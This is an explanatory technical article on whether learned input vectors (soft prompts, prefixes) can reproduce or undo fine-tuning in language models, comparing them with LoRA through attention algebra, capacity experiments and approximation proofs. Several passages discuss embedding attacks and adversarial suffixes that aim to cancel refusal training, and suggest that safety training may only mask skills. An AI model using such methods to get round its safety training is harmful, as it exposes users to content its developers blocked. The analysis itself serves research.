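# How Much Fine-Tuned Behavior Can Be Reproduced or Undone from Embedding Space Alone

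## Four ways to change what a language model does

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and it writes by repeating this prediction. What it writes depends on its input and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want different behavior usually change the weights by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and training it further on examples of what they want.

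A second way to change what a model does is to leave its weights alone and search for an input that produces the wanted behavior. The input need not be text, because anyone who runs the model directly can feed it vectors of numbers that correspond to no word. If such inputs can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, a few thousand numbers could replace a retrained model. They might also cancel those effects, in which case anyone who supplied the right input could turn off the safety behavior that developers trained into the model.

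### Tokens, embeddings and layers

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The running example will be Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023 with about 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and does all further computation on these vectors. Embedding space is the set of all vectors of that length. Only 32,000 of them belong to tokens, but the model can compute on the others in the same way, even though no typed text can produce them.

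The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The attention part computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with later positions masked out.

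Both parts add their results to the vector they work on rather than overwriting it. An embedding therefore has a direct path from the bottom of the stack to the top, called the residual path, and picks up additions along the way. At the top, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Attention is the only way information moves between positions, so a token in a prompt influences later tokens only through the keys and values computed for it at each layer. Software that runs these models caches these keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

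### Prompts of words, of vectors, and of keys and values

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, such as an instruction placed before the user's text or a chatbot's hidden system prompt. The model has no separate channel for such instructions. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that the system prompt, the user's text and the model's own earlier output form a single sequence.

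A soft prompt drops the requirement that the prompt be text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a short run of free vectors ahead of the embeddings of the user's text. They adjusted those vectors by gradient descent to make the right answers more probable, and kept the weights fixed. Each free vector is a virtual token. With m of them, the first layer receives

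s₁, …, sₘ, e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and only the s vectors change in training. The vectors can start at random points or at real words. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes a version that starts from the embeddings of a written prompt and lets the optimizer move them from there. Lester and colleagues found that when they started from the names of the possible answers, the learned vectors usually stayed nearest to those names. Beyond that they could not interpret what the prompts had become.

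Prefix tuning, described in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), inserts learned vectors at every layer of the model, as extra keys and values that all later positions can attend to. The paper came out in January 2021, three months before Lester's soft prompts. Li and Liang had considered learning input vectors alone but judged them too weak. On a task of describing restaurants from a table of facts, their full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts, while the best input-only version scored 62.2.

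### Why each kind of prompt contains the one before

Any hard prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors are token embeddings. Any soft prompt is also a prefix, because later positions depend on its m vectors only through the m keys and m values they produce at each layer. A prefix with the same keys and values leaves every later computation unchanged. Petrov and colleagues give this construction, as does *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026), which adds that an ordinary text prompt is a prefix that nobody has optimized.

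A text prompt can't always reproduce the effect of a soft prompt, nor can a soft prompt always reproduce that of a prefix. When Petrov and colleagues gave the first Llama 7B model each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single virtual token, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and that search was not exhaustive. Soft prompts are more limited than prefixes because they have fewer adjustable numbers. Twenty virtual tokens have 81,920, from which the frozen model computes keys and values containing about 5.2 million numbers. Soft prompts can therefore produce only a very small fraction of all prefixes of that length.

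If no prefix of a given length can produce some behavior, then no soft prompt or text of that length can either, so prefix tuning gives an upper bound on what both can do. But a prefix that produces a behavior does not show that a soft prompt can, because the prefix may use keys and values that no input vector generates.

The argument assumes that the learned vectors come before the user's text. Vectors placed after the text can attend to it, so their keys and values change with each request, and a single fixed prefix can no longer reproduce them. The bound then holds only for each request separately. Even when the bound holds, a larger set of options does not mean that training will find a better one. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) compared the two methods as ways to store what a model had learned from solving problems, and prefix tuning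 did worse overall than soft prompts despite having more trainable parameters.

### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common alternative that usually trains far fewer parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. The correction BA then depends on only eight combinations of the input, and its output is a combination of only eight directions. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. LoRA can make roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning if it is applied to every matrix at maximum rank and the bias terms are trained too.

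After training, BA can be added to W, and the merged model then takes no more computation to run than the original, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes. A prefix stays a separate object that occupies positions in the attention computation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies it as an extension of the network rather than a movement of its weights. In the paper's geometry, the family of models that prefixes can produce does not include the original model, probably because attention weights are always positive, so an added position takes some attention from the others whatever it contains.

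The ordering of text, soft prompt and prefix does not extend to LoRA, because neither prefixes nor LoRA can do everything the other can. Gupta and colleagues prove that a prefix can add directions to an attention layer's output that a low-rank update cannot. Petrov and colleagues prove that prefixes are limited in how they can change attention among the user's own tokens.

The sizes are easy to work out for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096:

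| Method | Calculation | Learned numbers | Relative to 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 virtual tokens | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 2 × 32 × 20 × 4,096 | 5,242,880 | 0.07% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 2 × 64 × 4,096 × 8 | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | about 7 billion | 100% |

The 2 in the prefix row stands for one key and one value at each position. Some authors, including Xiao and Zhu, count half as many because they learn one vector per layer and position, from which the frozen weights compute both the key and the value. Newer models often share keys and values between attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has the same depth and width, sharing cuts the prefix figure to about 1.3 million. In the LoRA row, the 2 stands for the pair A and B, and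 the 64 stands for two weight matrices in each of 32 layers.

The prefix and the LoRA update are about the same size, but only the LoRA update changes the model's weights. Its 4.2 million numbers alter 64 matrices with over a billion entries in total, and every token the model processes passes through those matrices. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a survey of such methods by Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), LoRA typically trains 0.01 to 0.5% of a model's parameters and changes about 30% of them.

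A soft prompt would need 1,280 virtual tokens to match the prefix in size, but making soft prompts longer has not reliably improved performance. Hu and colleagues found that performance on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, dropped significantly when a soft prompt exceeded 256 virtual tokens or a prefix exceeded 32. They suspected that long runs of learned vectors make the input too different from the model's training data.

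### Safety training and refusal

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text. In Xiao and Zhu's example, a model asked how to build a weapon may well list the steps. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, typically in two stages. They first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then people rank its answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's weights toward answers that score well. Part of the aim is for the model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse such requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Of the fine-tuned behaviors discussed here, this one has the most at stake because some people want to remove it. They use embedding attacks, which search for input vectors that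 make the model stop behaving as safety training taught it to.

### Reproducing and undoing, stated exactly

θ₀ denotes the original weights, θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, x a user's text, y a response and s a sequence of learned vectors.

To reproduce the fine-tuning is to find one s such that the original model, given s and x, answers as the fine-tuned model answers x:

p(y | s, x; θ₀) ≈ p(y | x; θ₁) for all x in some range X.

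To undo it is to find one s such that the fine-tuned model, given s and x, answers as the original did:

p(y | s, x; θ₁) ≈ p(y | x; θ₀) for all x in X.

The sign ≈ has to be defined by some measure of closeness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a strict measure, since it is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. Xiao and Zhu describe learning vectors that minimize this divergence to replace a long written prompt. The same procedure can be used to try to reproduce fine-tuned behavior if the target is the fine-tuned model's answers instead of the prompted model's. Most experiments use looser measures, such as test accuracy or the share of requests the model refuses. Attackers require even less, because they want to remove the refusal and do not care whether the answer matches the one the original model would have given, so a successful attack is a weaker result than fully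 undoing the fine-tuning.

There is no reason to expect the same answer to both questions. Reproducing fine-tuned behavior requires getting the original model to do something that further training put into the weights, while undoing it requires getting the fine-tuned model to do something it did before, which the new weights may still support.

The range X matters as much as the measure. If X has only one x in it, s can contain the answer. For example, putting "say Paris" before a question about the capital of France can produce the right answer without teaching the model any geography, and an optimizer working on free vectors can do the same thing less visibly. Li and Liang cite earlier work by Subramani and colleagues (2020), who got a frozen language model to reproduce arbitrary sentences by optimizing a separate vector for each sentence, with each vector useless for the other sentences.

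A count by Petrov and colleagues shows how wide the gap is. Suppose that the question and answer are one token each, with a vocabulary of 32,000, so that each question has 32,000 possible answers. The number of rules that assign an answer to every question is then 32,000 to the power 32,000, which has about 144,000 digits. A one-token hard prompt can select at most 32,000 of those rules, whereas fine-tuning changes the rule itself. If a hundred vectors each work on one request, they show that a hundred answers could be produced. A single vector s that works on a hundred requests, and on others absent from its training, is evidence that an input has changed the rule too.

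## What a learned prefix can change inside an attention layer

Any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to text and soft prompts of the same length placed before the user's words. Petrov and colleagues found one such limit by comparing a single attention head's output with and without a prefix. Their short derivation holds for any weights, but it is harder to determine how much it implies for a model with dozens of layers.

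### How a prefix changes attention

Take one head and one position i. If zᵢⱼ is the score between the query at i and the key at j, the attention weight on position j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵢᵣ)

The sum runs over the content, meaning the user's text and whatever the model has written after it. A learned position placed in front of the content has a score zᵢ₀ of its own, which adds exp(zᵢ₀) to the denominator. The numerators for the content stay as they were, because the prefix has not changed the query at i or the key at j. If λᵢ is the share of attention that now goes to the prefix, the new weight on each content token is

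A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − λᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 7 and 3, which give them attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a prefix with an exponentiated score of 10 raises the total to 20, so the tokens' weights fall to 0.35 and 0.15. If the prefix's exponentiated score is 90 instead, their weights fall to 0.07 and 0.03. The first token always gets 7/3 times as much attention as the second, and no prefix can put the second one ahead. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends to "salad" more than to any other content token, no prefix can change that.

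The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. With tᵢ for the old output and v₀ for the prefix's value vector, the new output is

t′ᵢ = λᵢ v₀ + (1 − λᵢ) tᵢ

The new output lies on the straight line from the old output to v₀. Because v₀ is the same for every request and position, the text can affect only how far the output moves along that line. Each head in a layer has its own share and its own v₀. He et al. published a similar analysis in 2021 but did not ask what it ruled out.

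To check the formulas on a real model, Petrov and colleagues added a one-position prefix to the first layer of Llama 7B. They gave the model a line of table data and a sentence describing it, then rescaled the twelfth head's attention weights on the content to sum to one. The rescaled weights matched the head's attention without the prefix, and the head's output matched the formula's prediction.

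In some newer models, part of the attention a prefix takes would not have gone to the content anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, called a sink, which absorbs attention without contributing a value. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that the sink takes between 13 and 70 percent of the attention, depending on the layer, and that learned prefix keys take over part of that share in the first layers. The sink doesn't affect the ratios within a layer, because it only adds another term to the same denominator.

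### What a weight change does instead

Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, which changes the attention scores themselves. If H is the product of the two matrices and ΔH is the change in it, the score between tokens with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ gains a term proportional to xᵢᵀ ΔH xⱼ. To swap attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second token's score has to rise by about 1.7 relative to the first. Because the added term depends on both tokens, fine-tuning can do this for some pairs while leaving others nearly unchanged. It can also change the value matrix, which changes what a token contributes when another token attends to it.

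Weight changes also have limits. Gupta and colleagues point out that LoRA applied only to the query and key matrices can re-weight the value vectors already in the context but cannot add new ones, as a prefix can. When LoRA changes the value matrix too, their theorem compares the number of prefix positions with the smaller of LoRA's rank and the rank of the context. The method with the larger number can push the layer's output in more new directions, as long as there are that many left to add. By this measure, a 100-position prefix is more expressive than a rank-8 LoRA update, although it still can't reorder the attention in its own layer.

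One can even write the effect of a prefix as a weight change. Suppose that without the prefix a vector a would enter the feed-forward part of the layer, and that the prefix shifts it by δ. If W is the first matrix there, then

W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and ΔW has rank one. *Learning without training* (2025) develops this equivalence for context in general, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to any token and to layers with realistic skip connections. This might seem to make a prefix as good as a rank-one LoRA update. But ΔW contains a, so it is a different matrix at each position and for each request, and the model never stores any of them. LoRA learns one matrix, which then acts on everything the model reads. The equivalence describes what a given prefix did to a given input, and it gives no way to choose a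 prefix that would imitate a particular LoRA update on all inputs.

### Longer prefixes

A prefix with m positions supplies m value vectors, and the output becomes

t′ᵢ = Σₖ λᵢₖ vₖ + (1 − Σₖ λᵢₖ) tᵢ

The added part lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions, and it can't reach all of that subspace because attention weights are positive. Li and colleagues note that the output always moves towards some average of the prefix's value vectors. Unlike a single position, a longer prefix can move the output in different directions depending on the text, because different queries can favor different prefix positions.

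Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to classify the emotion in a text. They then looked at how the last input token, where the model chooses the class, divided its attention among the ten positions. In the first layer, the division hardly changed from one input to another, so the ten vectors acted as a single vector. The division varied more in some other layers, and in the third layer the shares of three positions varied widely.

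Their suggested explanation is that each learned vector must both attract attention through its key and push the output the right way through its value. This explanation can only apply where one learned vector supplies both, because the conflict doesn't arise when the key and value are learned separately, as in many versions of prefix tuning.

### The next layer up

The ratios are certain to match the original model's only in the lowest layer that has a prefix. Above it, the content's own queries, keys and values have changed. Petrov and colleagues work through a case with two attention layers and nothing in between. Let μ be the prefix's value vector in the first layer and H the product of the query and key matrices in the second. If every position gives the first-layer prefix the same share λ, the second-layer score between positions i and j is proportional to

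λ² μᵀHμ + λ(1−λ) tᵢᵀHμ + λ(1−λ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1−λ)² tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The terms without tⱼ are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. This leaves the old score multiplied by (1−λ)², plus a bonus that depends only on token j. If λ is one half, the old scores shrink to a quarter, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.55 and 0.45. A bonus of about 1.06 for the second token would then change them to 0.3 and 0.7.

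A prefix can therefore reorder attention in the next layer, but it gives a token the same bonus for every query, whereas fine-tuning can raise the token's score for one query and lower it for another. When the shares differ between positions, fewer terms cancel, but there is still no new term that compares the two tokens directly.

Petrov and colleagues take this as evidence that prefixes remain weaker than fine-tuning in deep models. The evidence is suggestive, but real models have feed-forward layers between their attention layers, and these can turn a fixed shift into changes that depend on the text in complicated ways. Li and colleagues, who restate the one-layer result as a theorem, say explicitly that it does not prove anything impossible for a whole network.

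Petrov and colleagues have also softened their original claim. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they wrote that prefix tuning was "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and could not learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the version published at a 2024 conference, they wrote that it is "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" learn those tasks. There they also cite a proof by the same group that, for some specially chosen weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function.

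### Sorting, combining and counting

Petrov and colleagues ran several experiments on transformers small enough to inspect, to test whether training finds a way around the one-layer limit. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits, each from 0 to 7, into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, but the model lost its ability to sort in ascending order. A one-position prefix scored 0% on average over ten runs.

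The attention weights fit the theory. When writing the first digit of its answer, the original model attends to the smallest digits in the input, while the fine-tuned model attends to the largest. With the prefix, the original model still attends to the zeros. Given an input containing two zeros, it wrote 0, 0, 0, 1 and then only 3s. A single-layer model is the hardest possible case for a prefix because it has no later layer in which to reorder attention.

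Prefixes did much better at selecting among tasks the model had already learned. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model, this time with four heads, on an equal mix of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit, and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix trained for a single task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%, depending on the task.

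The heads had already specialized, with one attending first to small digits, one to large digits, and two to the input in order. Petrov and colleagues think that the model prepares all four answers in parallel, in different directions of its internal vectors, and that the fixed shift from the prefix causes the feed-forward part to select one. The internal vectors at the last input position support this, since they clustered by task with a prefix but were unrelated to the coming answer without one. The researchers suspect for the same reason that safety training masks unwanted skills rather than removing them.

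Results varied widely on tasks the model had never seen. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-position prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, which combines two skills the model already had. It reached only 1% on the double histogram, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. This task is not inherently hard, since a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly.

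Petrov and colleagues tested whether the 12-position prefix failed only because it has few learned parameters. They gave LoRA the same number, using a four-layer model trained in the same way. Rank-one LoRA reached 92% on the double histogram, while the prefix got 0%.

This rules out parameter count as the explanation, but it does not establish that fixed attention is the cause. LoRA changed only the feed-forward matrices in this experiment, so it could alter attention only by changing the inputs to later layers, which a prefix can also do. A more likely explanation is that the effect of changing a feed-forward matrix depends on each token's content, while the prefix adds nearly the same vector at every position.

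In further runs, prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 positions still did not teach the double histogram to models of 4, 16 and 32 layers. But one other task was an exception to the idea that prefixes only combine known skills. The task was to replace every digit that occurs fewer than N times with a zero, where N is the first digit of the sequence. This requires counting, as the double histogram does, yet the 100-position prefixes reached about 50% in the two larger models. Petrov and colleagues concede that combining known skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

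Scores of zero also need careful interpretation, because a prefix can fail when suitable vectors exist but the optimizer doesn't find them. In the 32-layer model, the 50-position prefix failed to learn three of the four tasks that the model had been trained on, even though shorter and longer prefixes learned them. Suitable vectors very probably existed at that length too. This result comes from a single run.

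All these models are tiny, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to large ones. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) found a much smaller gap at a larger scale. It trains a network to produce either a prefix or a LoRA update for a frozen model, which then carries out the task. When the prefix and LoRA update were the same size and training compute was equal, the prefix version gave exactly the right answer 50.4% of the time and the LoRA version 56.5%. Ordinary prompting scored 9.8%. A larger LoRA update, of rank 64 instead of 18, reached 65.7%.

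### Learned vectors after the user's text

The theory assumes that the learned keys and values do not depend on the request. This holds for a prefix, and also for suffix tuning, where training fixes keys and values for every layer and the model treats them as coming after the user's text.

It fails for a soft prompt in that position, because from the second layer on, the soft prompt's keys and values depend on the request. For any one query, the soft prompt still leaves the ratios among the attention weights on the user's tokens unchanged, since it only adds terms to the softmax denominator. But it now moves the head's output towards something the model has computed from the request, using all the abilities already in its weights, rather than towards a fixed point.

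A soft prompt placed after the user's text has less influence than a prefix in one respect, because earlier positions in a language model cannot attend to later ones. It therefore cannot change the keys and values of the user's text in any layer, and can affect only what comes after it. Petrov and colleagues consider it an open question whether vectors after the text can do more than vectors before it. The question matters for attacks on safety training because the theory does not cover the position of an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request so that the model won't refuse it.

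### Competition between the prefix and the input

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for why prefixes do badly in current models. They accept that fixed attention patterns limit shallow transformers but argue that deep ones do not have this limitation. As evidence, they compared attention in the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat with and without a trained prefix. The pattern over the real tokens changed a good deal, even after they removed the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining attention weights.

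This is consistent with the algebra, which predicts fixed ratios only in the lowest layer with a prefix, but it makes those ratios a less convincing explanation for poor results in a 32-layer model. The evidence is thin because the comparison used only one input from each of two datasets.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far different methods moved a model's internal vectors, using a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. In the 18th layer of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the score was 0.998 after LoRA. It was 0.880 with a prefix of 16 positions, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. They treat these scores as an approximate measure of changes in attention, which is doubtful because a fixed vector added to every position's output can move the internal vectors without changing any attention ratio in that layer. The scores do show that a prefix moves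 the vectors far more than LoRA does, and that longer prefixes move them more.

Wang and colleagues blame the factor 1 − λ, which splits a fixed total of attention between the prefix and the input. If all positions scored equally, a 32-position prefix would take half of the attention from a 32-token input, and the model would lose much of the information it needs about the request. The same prefix would take only 1% from a 3,168-token input and would have little effect. Training can raise or lower the prefix's scores, but the same setting has to work for both short and long inputs. The problem would be worse for models that write long chains of reasoning, since every token they write also takes a share of the attention.

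Their remedy is to take the prefix out of the softmax. In PrefixMemory-Tuning, a head's output is

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + φ(qᵢ)ᵀM

where qᵢ is the query, φ is a simple fixed function applied to each of its entries, and M is a learned matrix. The original output keeps its full weight, and the size of the added vector does not depend on the length of the input. The tokens in the earlier example would keep weights of exactly 0.7 and 0.3.

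The test used three classification tasks, with one training example per class. GoEmotions asks for the emotion in a Reddit comment, DBpedia for the topic of an encyclopedia entry, and the BigBench task for the answer to a question about dates. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Task | Prefix, 32 positions | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
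| Llama 2 7B Chat | DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat the ordinary prefix by 29.4 points on average, and LoRA by 8.1. Within a single layer, it has no more power to reorder attention than a prefix does, so its advantage is evidence against fixed attention as the main problem. The prefix's results on individual tasks are further evidence. Llama 2 with a prefix did little better than guessing on GoEmotions, which has 28 classes, and on BigBench, which has six. Naming an emotion should mostly require skills that a chat model already has, and in the toy experiments such skills were easy to select with a prefix.

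The results are weaker evidence that competition is the cause. PrefixMemory-Tuning also replaces the prefix's few value vectors with a full matrix, so the added vector can vary much more with the query. In the last layer of Qwen2.5, Wang and colleagues found that the vectors added by the ordinary prefix were concentrated in a few directions, while those added by the new method spread over many. This fits Petrov and colleagues' claim that prefixes push in too few directions at least as well as it fits the competition account. The new method also trains more parameters, 16.9 million in Llama 2 7B compared with about 8.4 million for a 32-position prefix.

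Training may also account for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues report a single constant learning rate of 0.00002 for their experiments, and a rate that suits one method can leave another undertrained. They call their method a proof of concept, tested on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and say they have not thoroughly tested its components separately. Testing an ordinary prefix outside the softmax, without adding the matrix, would show how much of the improvement comes from ending the competition between prefix and input for attention.

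## How much information a learned prompt can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits of information, since 2 to the power 15 is 32,768. An embedding of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, can hold 65,536 bits, about as many as 4,400 text tokens. Twenty virtual tokens can hold 1.3 million bits, while twenty text tokens carry at most about 300.

This count sets a limit that holds for any weights. A model that always picks its most probable next token produces one output for each input, so a single vector can select among at most 2^65,536 different outputs. The limit does not restrict the length of those outputs, because a model can continue a predictable text for a long time with no further information. The actual number of different outputs may be far below the limit, because many different vectors lead to the same text.

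### One virtual token in a specially built model

Petrov and colleagues proved that a transformer with weights designed for the purpose can use this capacity. Their first theorem covers output with no user text. For any vocabulary size V and output length N, there is a transformer with one attention layer that can write any of the Vᴺ possible sequences, with a single virtual token determining which one. That token is a vector of N numbers, one for each output token. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the sequence 4, 1, 8 becomes the vector (0.3, 0, 0.7), and the model turns one of these numbers back into a token at each step. An ordinary token in the same place could select from at most V sequences.

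The second theorem covers one-token questions with one-token answers. It makes the embedding as wide as the vocabulary, so one vector can serve as a complete lookup table, with one number for the answer to each possible question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a table takes about 480,000 bits, roughly seven times what a Llama 2 7B embedding holds at 16 bits per number. Selecting any possible table would therefore take at least eight such embeddings, whatever the model's weights. Longer answers need more virtual tokens, and longer questions need a deeper model.

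In their count on the first Llama 7B, single tokens produced 24,426 continuations and single vectors produced at least 46,812. That is 14.6 and 15.5 bits, so the search demonstrated less than one extra bit. The count is weak evidence of how much of the available capacity a real model uses. A better test is to pick a text first and then look for a vector that produces it.

### Storing a text in one vector

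Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single learned vector can carry in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. For each text, they put one trainable vector in front of it, froze the model, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the model predict each next token. They tried 50 book excerpts at each of several lengths, and counted a length as reached if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,568 tokens.

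Part of this comes from the model's knowledge of English, which makes many tokens easy to guess. To separate the model's contribution from the vector's, Kuratov and colleagues also used random sequences of words and measured the vector's information gain. A model's cross-entropy on a text is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, and the information gain is the number of bits the vector saves.

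| Model | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens | Gain on books, bits | Gain on random words, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

For the Llama models, the gain in bits is nearly the same for both kinds of text, although the book texts are 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. Each model therefore seems to have a fixed limit on how many bits a vector can provide. The model can reproduce a text whose total cross-entropy is below this limit. If the cross-entropy is higher, the vector reduces it by roughly the limit and some errors remain. Memorized training data does not explain the results, since fan fiction published after October 2024 gave the same maximum of 1,568 tokens.

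The budget of Llama 3.1 8B is about 7% of the 65,536 bits available. Kuratov and colleagues put utilization at about 28% because they compare numbers of tokens, which counts every token as equally informative, even one that is easy to guess. The amount of text stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors, 14 times as many as in one.

Kuratov and colleagues measured these accuracies by teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, even after it has made a mistake. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) also let the model write freely from the vector. For 1,568-token texts, Llama 3.1 8B had 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing but averaged only 40% when writing freely. The standard deviation was 49 points, which suggests that the model reproduced most texts either almost completely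 or hardly at all. In other runs, the few errors under teacher forcing were nearly always in the first two tokens, and when the model wrote freely, everything after them went wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues then required perfect reproduction. They trained the vector on the first token alone, added the second once the model got the first right, and kept adding tokens until the model could no longer reproduce them all within a set amount of optimization. Vectors for Llama 3.1 8B still stored 1,438 tokens on average, which shows that the large capacity is real.

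A vector's capacity also depends on the layers that decode it. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first one, two or four layers and briefly retrained it, one vector stored 97, 184 and 400 tokens, respectively. They report that capacity rises with depth in every model family, but in their own figures SmolLM2 1.7B stored 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, perhaps because only the shortened version was retrained.

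### Why a stored text is not a learned behavior

In these experiments the vector has to make the model produce one fixed text, with no request to respond to, so the range X contains a single item and s can contain the answer. A vector with room for hundreds of random words can easily hold the opening of a forbidden answer. If an attacker optimizes a separate vector for each harmful request, success may therefore show only that the vector encoded the start of the response.

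Storing a text in a vector can damage the model's other abilities. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. When Tarasov and colleagues put a vector that stored the passage in front of the passage, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write out its answer, accuracy fell to almost zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm.

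They traced the damage by preventing the model from attending to the vector in selected layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the stored text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. This counts against the simplest form of the idea that learned vectors do harm by drawing attention away from the input, though a vector trained to do a task might behave differently.

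### Proofs that prompts can produce almost any function

To change behavior, one prompt has to lead to the right output for many inputs. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is possible for a broad class of functions, those whose output changes at most L times as fast as their input. Given L, the size of the input and an error tolerance, the paper constructs one transformer and fixes one prompt length. For every function in the class, some prompt of that length makes the transformer approximate the function with an average error below the tolerance.

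The proof uses the prompt as an index. It rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid with spacing δ, which leaves a finite number of functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. It then constructs weights that apply the function matching the prompt. Because the prompt's numbers also lie on the grid, the prompt has to be long to index every function. If an input has m tokens of d numbers each, there are (1/δ)ᵈᵐ possible inputs, and the prompt needs at least m(1/δ)ᵈᵐ virtual tokens. For two tokens of four numbers each, rounded to tenths, this is 200 million virtual tokens.

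Petrov, Bibi and Torr's 2024 proof uses a model with a single attention head and shows how fast the error falls, but it also needs specially chosen weights.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed that requirement for a very simple model. Theirs has one attention head, no feed-forward part, and random weights that nobody has trained. The input is a single point x, and the output is a number. Their prompt makes the head carry out a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at x by averaging known values y₁, …, yₙ at the points x₁, …, xₙ, with weights

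exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

so that nearby points count most. The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so it is enough to match the exponents. Expanding the square gives

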